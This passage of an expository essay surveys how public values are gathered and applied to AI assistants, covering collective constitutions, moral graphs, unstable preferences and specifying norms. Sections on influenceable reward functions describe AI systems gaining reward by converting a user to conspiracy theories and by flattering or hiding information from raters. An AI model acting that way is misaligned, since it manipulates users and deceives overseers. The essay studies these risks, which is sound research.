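- Everyone's judgements count equally.
- Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- The group accepts either each proposition or its opposite, and never contradicts itself.

No rule meets all four if the propositions include two conditions and a conclusion that requires both. The table proves this for three people. If everyone counts equally and the rule treats every proposition alike, only the number of supporters can matter. "She wants frankness", "it will not seriously harm her" and "a blunt verdict is wrong" each have two supporters. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three propositions and contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the group must accept that she doesn't want frankness, that the verdict will seriously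 harm her and that a blunt verdict is right, which is also a contradiction.

The same argument works for larger odd numbers of people if their opinions are divided in a suitable way. For an even number, it is enough that people split evenly on a single condition. The condition and its opposite then have equal support, so the rule would have to accept both or neither.

### Ways out of the dilemma

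A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the requirements. It could vote only on the conditions and let the rule determine the conclusion, which means treating conditions and conclusions differently. The result is a verdict in favor of bluntness, which two of the three members oppose. Or it could vote only on whether to be blunt. That rules out bluntness but leaves the group without a shared reason, and so with little basis for deciding how to treat the next user.

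Requiring more than two-thirds support would prevent a contradiction here, but then none of the propositions would pass. Another approach is to pick the consistent set of judgements that differs least from everyone's individual ones, but in this case the three people's own positions tie for closest.

One could also give more weight to the people who know most about the question. The user knows better than strangers whether she wants frankness, and someone familiar with her finances or health may be the best judge of what would harm her. This seems sensible for facts about one person, but it helps less with general questions, such as how much kindness should matter.

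Discussion might prevent the dilemma from arising. List later showed that majority judgements are consistent if people can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The three people in the table can't be arranged this way, and discussion doesn't guarantee that a group can be.

Voting on the conditions makes most sense when people understand them better than they understand the act, and when the system must handle many cases that nobody has voted on, as an assistant for the public constantly must. But its developers should then expect it to do some things that most people would reject if asked directly. If most people reject an act that their stated reasons support, they may have left out a reason, so developers would do well to ask about both the act and the reasons.

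### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

The best-known attempt to train a model on the public's stated values began in 2023, when the AI company Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own.

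The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes in total.

Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, and reworded others, which left 275 statements. They removed one saying that the AI should report illegal activity because, as Huang and colleagues explain, changing a constitution can't give a model the ability to do this. The reason is fair, but it meant that people couldn't vote on a request about how the company should run its product.

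To find statements with broad support, software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Huang and colleagues then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated chances that a member of each group agrees with it:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Group A had 708 members and group B had 386, which adds up to more than the 1,002 participants the paper reports. Suppose 97% of group A and 62% of group B agree with one statement, while 80% of group A and 92% of group B agree with another. Overall support is nearly the same, at about 85% and 84%, but the first statement scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would be included.

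The score protects a minority if the software recognises it as a group. A small minority scattered across both groups has little protection, which supports the remark in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement that 90% of every group accepts scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four, which would be too low.

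Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off for a practical reason rather than from a theory of consensus. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's top 95, because they expected training to go more smoothly if the two documents were similar in length and density. They then merged overlapping statements so that an idea wouldn't count more because several people had submitted it. For example, a request for thoughtful, truthful answers and another for honest information became one principle covering both. The final constitution had 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

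Polis participants vote on one statement at a time, so the discursive dilemma could in principle arise, but the high cut-off makes it less likely. With equal support in both groups, a statement needs about 85% in each. If people voted consistently and on every statement, a contradiction would require at least seven statements that can't all be true, with nearly everyone accepting six of them. In practice people voted on only a fraction of the statements, so this minimum isn't guaranteed. A high cut-off also favours statements that are hard to object to, which are often vague. Klingefjord and colleagues complain, for example, about a principle of choosing the response with "the most good qualities".

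Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. In this kind of training, a language model compares answers using the constitution's principles, and its comparisons replace many of the human ones. The two models did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and it tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to answer.

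The experiment shows that a developer can use the public's principles without making a model less capable. It can't show that public participation reduced the bias, since Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles themselves. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) observed that researchers had not yet investigated whether models trained this way follow any specific principle.

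### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to avoid vague statements. They also doubted that voting suits values, because people's values depend on their circumstances and can improve as they learn, and an average would ignore both. In their alternative, moral graph elicitation, each participant first picks a question that someone might ask an AI, then talks with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which asks what the AI should consider in its reply.

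People often begin with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot then asks what they paid attention to when they made a similar choice, or what someone they admire paid attention to. It sets aside anything that matters only as a means to an end. For instance, a person choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend will check that it's open, but what they care about is whether they can have an intimate conversation there.

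The system condenses what remains into a "values card", which has a title, a short description and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit the card until it seems right. If someone has already produced a card with the same meaning, the system offers that one instead and asks whether it fits.

In the business plan case, two people might both start by asking for honesty. One turns out to pay attention to what the user could lose if she goes ahead, and the other to parts of the plan she could still improve. They would get different cards, so the method directly addresses the problem Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found with the word "truthful".

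Participants then compare cards in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. One value counts as wiser than another in that context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the older value. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the older one, or balance it with something else that matters. To help participants judge, GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one value to the other. Each participant reads three of these stories and says whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the system draws an arrow from the older value to the wiser one and labels it with the context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

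The system ranks the values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. Suppose participants think value A is wiser than value B, and value D is wiser than A. In a simple version, each value starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its total to the value judged wiser. B has 1 point, A has 1.85 and D has about 2.57. D wins although nobody compared it with B, and it can win even if few people considered it. This is reasonable only if A being wiser than B, and D being wiser than A, means that D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this over a single step and say that it needs more research.

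### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation, using three deliberately divisive questions. A Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do, a parent asked for help with a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and someone asked which weapons the January 6th rioters had used. The process took a median of 15 minutes. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The arrows formed one small cycle, which the researchers left out of the ranking.

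Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. Participants also saw their own value's position next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% thought the position was fair. The researchers compared the moral graph with two Polis exercises of 300 people each, and it did better on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy.

The 89.1% measures how people felt about taking part. It doesn't show that they would like the resulting assistant, because Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't trained one. It also doesn't show that the graph represents anyone who didn't take part, in the US or elsewhere. The process might make people feel well represented whatever happened to their answers, since, unlike Polis, it gave them a long conversation about their own lives and let them edit the result.

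The figure is even weaker evidence of agreement about abortion. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder. After the interview, that person's value joined the graph's branch on religion. The winning value there was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which the AI should consider the girl's relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. Someone who believes that abortion is murder may accept this advice and still deny that her conscience should settle the matter. The method is designed to find the personal values behind political and ideological claims, so it may find agreement partly by setting aside what people disagree about.

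Another concern, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a convincing story might sway participants. They instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. One could test this by giving half of the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If most people in each half approved of the change they read about, the arrows would reflect how persuasive the stories were.

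Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the graph can rank expertise highly without anyone selecting experts. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result concerns only one value on one question, though, and that value came up in only 22% of the 60 conversations.

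To test whether values carry over to new situations, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards from all three questions. People chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time, which suggests that the cards aren't tied to the question that produced them. But the system had picked cards similar to each participant's own value. Some cards may also be so general that they suit almost any question, which is what the researchers dislike about constitutions.

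Bachmann and colleagues suggest a more direct check on any system that uses public input. The developer generates one answer with the input and one without it. If people prefer the answer that ignores their input, something has gone wrong. Applying this check to the moral graph would test how much people like answers based on it, which Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know.

### Thick models of value

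Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord were also among the lead authors on the December 2025 paper that makes the general case for "thick" models of value. A thick model has a structure that limits what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say. The list of things to pay attention to on a values card is one such structure. Thick models are meant to separate values from cravings and passing fads, represent shared norms, and preserve the reasons that make a value apply to new cases. For example, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life.

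Economists have tried to correct preferences instead, for example by disregarding choices that people make while addicted or poorly informed. Edelman and colleagues object that someone must then decide what counts as addiction or full information, and that this can't be determined from preferences. They are right, but the same objection applies to thick models. Someone has to decide that hours of scrolling are a compulsion rather than a form of connection, which is a normative assumption, like those needed to interpret the user's angry reply. The advantage of a thick model is that the assumption is written into its structure, where people can see it and object to it.

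### Asking for reasons about particular answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, designed to inform the company's model specification, the Model Spec. The participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, explained their rankings, and wrote criteria for a good answer.

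OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. That figure depends on how the model interpreted the document, and OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. The 80% would be easier to interpret if compared with how often participants agreed with one another.

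OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the document and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against the participants' stated reasons. The researcher noticed that people would want an assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part.

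After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. It based some of these decisions on concerns that participants had no chance to consider, such as whether a permissive rule could enable large-scale political manipulation. People who judge one answer at a time have little reason to think about what happens when a system gives that answer to millions of people. Discussing rules as well as cases has the advantage of prompting people to consider this, though here only the company did so. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

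Any method that infers a rule from cases can get the rule wrong. If readers of the business plan prefer the softened verdict and say it's "honest but not cruel", a researcher might write a rule that an assistant should always soften bad news, though the readers may have meant only that it shouldn't mock people. OpenAI says the way to find out is to go back and ask people about the proposed rule and its effects on the model's behaviour, but it had not done this.

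## What if a person's preferences change with time or setting?

A developer who goes back and asks people again may get different answers. Suppose that in March the user with the business plan wanted a blunt verdict, and in June, when she shows the assistant a new plan, she wants a softened one. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Noise: she finds the two styles about equally good and might have picked either one on either day.
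- New information: she has learned that blunt criticism makes her abandon plans she could have repaired.
- A different setting: in March she was at work, and in June her father had just died.
- A change of values: she used to care most about hearing the truth quickly, and now cares more about gentleness, including in how she treats other people.

If a person's answers differ because of noise, the assistant should average them. If she has learned something, it should drop the old answer. If the setting has changed, it should keep both answers and use each in the setting it applies to. If her values have changed, someone has to decide which values the assistant should follow, and more data won't settle that.

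A few extra questions can help tell these cases apart. If she gives two different answers within an hour, the cause is probably noise. Asking her in June how she would want feedback at work tests whether the setting affects her answer. But the categories overlap, since grief can begin as a temporary setting and later change what someone values.

### When one person needs two standards

Suppose an assistant can give feedback at any level of frankness from 0 to 10. At work the user wants a 9, and while grieving she wants a 2. A system that can't tell the two settings apart and minimizes its average squared error will settle on the average of her preferences across requests. If half her requests come from each setting, the average is 5.5, which is too gentle for work and too frank for grief. If nine requests in ten come from work, the average is 8.3, which is nearly right for work but 6.3 points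 too frank when she is grieving, when a mistake probably hurts most.

A system that learns from a person's choices can treat her as indifferent when her preference depends on the setting. Suppose she picks the frank answer in 9 of 10 comparisons at work and the gentle answer in 9 of 10 while grieving. Each answer wins half of all the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores. If the developer fitted the settings separately, the frank answer would score 2.2 points higher than the gentle one at work and 2.2 points lower in grief. The same problem of hidden context arises when data from different people are pooled.

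Recording the setting would help, but a developer must decide which settings matter. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on what changes people's preferences. Hunger changes how people judge risks and delays. People like a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, even though the odds are the same. They often plan to wait for a better reward and then take the immediate one. The user might be doing the same if she asks on Monday for a blunt verdict on Friday, then asks for encouragement when Friday comes.

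Some changes in preference seem to have a good reason behind them, such as when a grieving person wants different feedback. Others don't, such as when a choice depends on how a survival rate is worded. A record of choices doesn't show which kind of change occurred, so deciding which to respect and which to correct requires another normative assumption. Asking people to choose can also change their preferences. Kanwal and Tran report that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with.

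### How often people contradict themselves

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answers when the facts stay the same. They asked online participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 scenarios per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients, three meant to be easy choices and three meant to be hard, came up in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs. The researchers ran two studies with different facts about the patients, and analysed the answers of 19 people in one and 52 in the other.

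Stability here means how often a person gave their more common answer when shown the same pair repeatedly. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% for the easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the hard ones. In the smaller study, only one pair really divided people, and its stability was 89.7%. People thus departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs about 10–14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any repeated pair.

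This measure makes people look steadier than one might expect, because it can't fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would still score about 59% on average. A person who scores 86% would give different answers on two random occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A developer who asks a hard question only once could easily record an answer that the person wouldn't repeat.

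People don't seem to change their answers because they rush. On one hard pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. The number of facts to compare doesn't explain much either, because one easy pair differed in all five facts and people's answers to it were still 99% stable. How closely matched the two patients were mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, and found that people were less stable on hard pairs when the patients' weighted totals were nearly equal (a correlation of 0.43). This could mean that people were indifferent or unsure, and the researchers say they have no causal evidence. Developers can't simply leave out close cases, since these are the most informative about how someone weighs one fact against another.

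The researchers also tested whether people changed how they decided, by fitting a separate statistical model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, predictions from different sessions with the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for different people. Some of the mismatch comes from fitting models to limited data. When the researchers simulated a person who always followed one rule, the predictions matched on only 88.6% of pairs. They take the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated person never made random slips, so noise could account for some of the gap.

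*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a larger study of the same question, with more than 400 participants who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared twice in every session. A person's values probably don't change within a session, so the rate at which people reverse their answers within sessions gives a baseline for judging reversals between sessions. The study also groups participants by how stable their answers and their estimated way of deciding were, since different causes of change call for different responses.

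Both studies cover weeks rather than years, so they are better evidence about noise than about lasting changes in values. The participants in the kidney study were also mostly American and had nothing at stake. Doctors or patients might give steadier answers, or their answers might change for other reasons.

### Which of a person's selves should count

Even if an assistant can detect that a person's values have really changed, it is still unclear whether it should act on her past, present or future values. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative, meaning that people can't know beforehand what the experience is like and that going through it changes what they value. Having a child is a common example. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't fully imagine life as a parent, and once she is a parent, she may judge the decision by different values.

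*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on Paul to argue that an assistant that holds people to their present values could prevent the experiences through which they grow.

People may be less ignorant than Paul's argument suggests. A prospective parent can ask many parents how their lives changed, and their reports may predict her satisfaction better than her imagination does. But the reports don't address the other half of the argument, because they don't show why she should care about satisfying values she doesn't yet hold. Paul's argument also doesn't show that transformation is good. Addiction and life in a cult can change people's values profoundly, and an assistant would be right to discourage both.

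Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people should choose by a weighted sum of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the user once dreamed of running a business, has since come to prefer security, and would grow to like whichever life she chose:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the business | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Keep her job | 0 | 6 | 7 |

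With equal weights, starting the business wins by 7.3 to 4.3. If the past self gets no weight and the other two get half each, keeping the job wins by 6.5 to 6. Starting the business wins again if the past self gets just over 5% and the other two split the rest equally.

It isn't obvious how to weight the preferences of a person's past and present selves. If the present self chooses the weights, her present values still decide the outcome. Equal weights require a way of counting selves, and someone who changed her mind five times in her twenties would seem to have more past selves than someone who changed hers once. It's also hard to compare how strongly different selves hold their preferences, as it is with different people. It's doubtful, too, whether past selves should count, since they can no longer gain or lose anything. Yet many people feel bound by old commitments and would not want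 a single bad month to cancel them.

If an AI assistant could turn the user into someone who would rate either life a 10, the weighted sum would rise even if she had no reason to welcome the change.

### Systems that can change the preferences they serve

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study changing preferences with a mathematical model in which a person moves between mental states, each with its own reward function. The AI's actions affect both the world and the person's next mental state.

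In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. With his ordinary views, he scores each showing at −100. The first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his ordinary views. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. Three rounds of conspiracy theories then receive very different totals:

| Whose preferences judge | Total for three rounds |
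|---|---|
| Bob's at the time of each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 |

Judging each round by what Bob wants at the time can reward the system for converting him, even though it may seem the fairest approach. The system loses 100 points once and gains 100 in every later round, so converting him is its best policy when there are three or more rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems do something similar when they maximise clicks over a long period.

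Judging the system by Bob's final preferences gives it even more freedom, because his original objection no longer counts and the system benefits from changing his mind even if there is only one round. Standard training from human feedback resembles this case, since people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore score well by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

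A system that serves Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts with ordinary views, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and draw him back whenever he has doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It is a form of value lock-in, in which something blocks or slows change from earlier values. Such a system may even change the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. The system would get him to become a poet and keep him at it, however much he came to hate it.

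Carroll and colleagues also prove when a system that counts satisfaction at the time gains by changing someone, in a simple case where the person can change once and never change back. If the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, changing the person is the best policy over a long enough period. Suppose a frank assistant earns 6 points of satisfaction per session. Persuading the user to want only encouragement would lose 10 points once, but every later session would earn 8. The extra 2 points per session would make up the loss after five sessions, and the assistant's total would be higher from the sixth onward.

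A developer could remove this incentive by making the system plan only one step ahead, but no planning horizon prevents every kind of harmful influence. Some kinds increase the system's reward immediately and do their damage later. A one-step planner will choose clickbait, for example, while a system that plans further ahead can learn that clickbait makes users lose trust.

Other standards try to avoid influence more directly. A system could judge its actions by the preferences people would have had without it, but it would give up on helping them develop better ones. It could maximise satisfaction without changing how people's preferences would have developed, but in most of the examples that means doing nothing. It could follow a single privileged set of preferences, such as those a person would have after reflection, but someone must choose that set. Carroll and colleagues' strictest standard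 accepts a policy only if every mental state the person could reach ranks it at least as high as inaction. In Bob's case only inaction passes. A mathematics tutor might also fail this test if one possible version of the pupil would rather be left alone.

The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If Bob dreaded piano lessons at first and came to love them, the numbers could be the same as in a case of bad influence, though many people would be glad that someone had made him start. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which wishes count when someone changes.

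### How an out-of-date assistant could slow change

Lock-in can also arise when a system has no incentive to influence anyone and merely has an old picture of its user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero model this with three quantities. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the environment, meaning the values that would serve her best in current conditions. At each step they change as follows:

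M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration

The number λ sets how fast the assistant updates its record of the user, and w sets how fast the user learns from her environment. The number α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that record. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but a high α doesn't mean that the assistant serves her well.

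To find the long-run effect, leave out the last two terms and let the environment drift at a steady speed v. Eventually V and M drift at the same speed. The record can move at speed v only if λ(V − M) = v, so it stays v/λ behind the user. Substituting this into the equation for the user gives

v = −αv/λ + w(E − V)

and therefore

E − V = (α + λ)v/(λw)

This is how far the user lags behind her environment. The table uses the simulations' default settings, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, with a drift of v = 0.002. The last column uses the same equations to show how long the gap takes to halve after a single sudden shock, once any faster initial adjustment is over.

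| α | Lag under steady drift | Time to halve the gap after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 32 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 75 steps |

If α is positive, the lag grows without limit as λ approaches zero. When α is 0.1, the lag is 0.44 for a λ of 0.01 and 4.04 for a λ of 0.001. When α is zero, the assistant has no pull, so the lag stays at 0.04 however old the record is.

The user may not notice that she is falling behind. In the model, she relies on the assistant less as its record diverges from her values, with the chance that she uses it given by exp(−5 × difference²). Under these settings the difference is 0.02 whatever α is, so she uses the assistant 99.8% of the time while they both drift away from the environment. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and add that flattery would hide the difference and make the trap harder to escape.

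Tomašev and colleagues apply the equations to 1,000 simulated users, each with an assistant. After an extreme shock, users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 were still poorly adapted and heavily reliant on their assistants when the run ended. However, the run lasted only 150 steps. They also prove that the effects of a single shock eventually fade for any positive settings, so this kind of lock-in is long but not permanent.

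The delay can spread to society. In one extension, institutions move towards the average user's values at a rate κ, and the speed of social change becomes

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ is also 0.05, society changes at half its original speed when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1 and a sixth when α is 0.4. In another extension, the developer's written principles pull every assistant's record towards a fixed point. For example, two communities might have best values of +1 and −1, with principles at 0 that pull on the record as strongly as the user does. If α is 0.1, both communities end up halfway to 0, even if their members never meet.

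Much of this follows from how Tomašev and colleagues set up the model. The assistant learns about the environment only through the user, so its record is always further out of date than her own values, and by the model's measure of success she would do best not to use it. A real assistant, though, may know things that its user doesn't. The lag formula also assumes steady drift in one direction, whereas the environment in most of the simulations wanders at random.

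The model also assumes that the values that fit the environment are the right ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when society moves towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights. A lag of 0.20 would then do some good. Their proposed remedy has the same problem. They suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence and update faster when the user's values fit the environment badly, but the assistant would need some indication of which values fit well.

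### The risks of always updating

Faster updating works well in the model, where raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the lag at α = 0.4 from 0.20 to 0.056. But outside the model, a record that follows every change also follows noise. When someone's answers vary randomly around a fixed value, a record with λ = 0.1 picks up about 5% of the variance, and one with λ = 0.9 picks up 82%. An assistant that updated this fast might mistake one bad-tempered week for a change of character. A salesman who could sway the user for a few days could also change what her assistant did.

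The assistant may have caused the change in a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining doesn't necessarily correct this, because someone who has become a conspiracy theorist will ask for more conspiracy theories. Retraining on those requests then reinforces the system's own influence. The model by Tomašev and colleagues can't represent this danger, because its assistant only pulls people towards their own past values.

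Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's case, and most people would welcome it. But the participants' later approval can't justify the change, because people whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory would also approve of how their beliefs had changed.

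### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran, who presented their paper at a workshop in January 2026, think that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and that developers should therefore govern this influence. Under their proposal, which they call constructive alignment, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being subject to five constraints:

- It shouldn't create lasting conflict between the person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values.
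- The person, looking back at the end, should endorse what happened.
- The person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Factual errors that shape the person's preferences shouldn't grow.
- The less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The constraints partly make up for each other's gaps. An assistant that praised the weak business plan until the user was eager to invest her savings in it would break the rule about factual errors, even if she was delighted. The rule about looking back wouldn't be enough by itself, because it relies on final preferences, and Bob would pass it once converted.

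The proposal leaves its measures and thresholds open, and Kanwal and Tran report no test of it. Its limit on total influence also needs work. It adds up the distance between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step, so a small lasting change is counted again each time. A shift of 0.05 would reach a limit of 1 after 20 steps, even if the person's preferences never changed any further.

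The baseline is the hardest part to choose. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would be without the system helps to limit manipulation, but that this baseline doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may do harm. For education, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor. A pupil who came to love mathematics through an AI tutor might have very different preferences from those she would have had with no teaching, but very similar ones to those she would have developed with a good teacher.

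## Why do agreed values not settle what to do?

Suppose people's values did not change, and everyone agreed that an assistant should be honest and kind. The user with the weak business plan asks for a judgement, and the assistant can give a blunt verdict, a softened one with reasons, or only encouragement. Honesty seems to rule out giving only encouragement, and kindness rules out mocking her. But people who accept both values can still disagree about whether to give the blunt verdict or the softened one, and about how soft the softened one may be.

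Choosing the values more carefully doesn't remove the problem. McKinlay and colleagues point out that AI guidelines usually describe values in general terms. Developers have to interpret those values for each system, and may do so inconsistently.

### Five places where careful people disagree

Two careful advisers, Nora and Omar, could accept both values and want to help the user, yet disagree about whether a value applies. Suppose the user mentions that she is pitching the plan to a bank in an hour. Nora takes her message as a request for an assessment, so she thinks honesty applies and gives answer A. Omar takes it as a request for moral support. He thinks cheering someone on makes no claim about the plan, much as an actor on stage isn't lying, so he gives answer C.

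If there is no pitch and both agree that honesty applies, they have to decide what it means here. Nora thinks it means leaving the user with an accurate idea of her chances, while Omar thinks it means saying nothing he believes to be false. B passes Omar's test but fails Nora's if the user is likely to remember the compliments and forget the warning.

If Nora and Omar settle on Nora's meaning, they may find that the two values conflict, because the clearest wording is also the most hurtful. Nora puts honesty first whenever someone's money is at stake. Omar puts kindness first unless the harm would be serious, and he doesn't think losing part of one's savings is serious enough. They can't determine which order is right from "be honest and kind" alone.

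Even if Nora and Omar agreed on how to rank their values, they would still need to predict how the user will respond. Both want her to keep her savings, but they choose opposite answers because they expect different reactions to a blunt verdict. Nora expects it to make the user stop and think, while Omar expects the user to end the conversation and find a more flattering adviser.

Finally, they may see different options. Nora chooses between A, B and C, but Omar realises he could first ask the user how much of her own money she means to invest. A friend could also check on the user next week, but an assistant with no memory of the conversation couldn't, so the same values may require something different from it.

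These disagreements add up. If Nora and Omar agreed on each step nine times out of ten, and the steps were independent, they would agree on all five in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). They would give the same answer more often than that, since they could disagree on a step and still reach the same answer. Learning more about the user would help them predict her reaction, but it wouldn't settle what honesty means or which value comes first.

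### Deducing, weighing and narrowing

Philosophers have several accounts of how people get from a general principle to a particular act. In the simplest, people deduce the act from the principle. For example, if nobody should say what they believe to be false, and Nora believes that "this plan is wonderful" is false, then she shouldn't say it. Anyone can check this reasoning, and cases that are alike get the same answer. McKinlay and colleagues report that researchers value rule-based approaches for their clarity and predictability.

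The deduction works only because its second premise is easy to establish. To apply "don't be cruel" in the same way, Nora would need to know whether answer A is cruel, which is what she and Omar dispute. Two principles without exceptions can also together forbid every available act. McKinlay and colleagues mention a proposal to treat this as a warning that the designers should reconsider the task. That seems wise when designing a weapon, but an assistant has to reply to the user somehow, and even a refusal could be unkind.

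Another account is balancing. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that each duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it. This explains why an overridden duty still matters. If Nora decides that honesty outweighs kindness and gives the blunt verdict, she still has a reason to offer help afterwards.

The main objection is that nobody can say how much each duty weighs. "Honesty outweighed kindness" may describe Nora's decision without explaining it. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook on medical ethics relies on balancing, add some conditions. For instance, people should look for a better alternative before overriding a principle, and should infringe it no more than necessary. These conditions rule out careless decisions, but Nora and Omar could both meet them and still disagree.

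In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson argued that people can often resolve a conflict by specifying their norms instead. To specify a norm is to narrow it by adding clauses about when, where, how, by whom or for whom it holds. The clauses must be relevant to the original norm, and whatever someone does in following the narrower norm must also count as following the original. "Lie when it helps" is therefore not a specification of "be honest". Nora might specify the two values like this:

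- Honesty: when someone asks for a judgement and will stake money on it, state the main reasons for doubt in words they won't miss.
- Kindness: when giving bad news, use considerate words and offer help, but don't change the verdict.

Both norms favour a version of B with the warning in the first line, so the conflict is gone. Nora hasn't had to compare amounts of honesty and kindness. She can state her reasons, others can criticise them, and she can use the same norms with the next user.

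Omar can do this too. He might narrow honesty to "say nothing false when giving feedback" and kindness to "don't cause anxious people distress they haven't asked for". His norms don't conflict either, and they let him play the warning down. Richardson would choose the specification that fits best with everything else a person would accept on reflection. Omar's norms would allow a doctor to tell an anxious patient only the reassuring parts of a test result, as long as each part was true. If Omar can't accept that, he should revise them. If he can accept it, or replies that medicine is different, Richardson's test hasn't settled the matter. Critics suspect that people then fall back on weighing and call the result a specification. Even so, the patient's case gives Nora an argument against Omar's norms, which she wouldn't have if they had merely weighed the two values differently.

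### Do rules run out?

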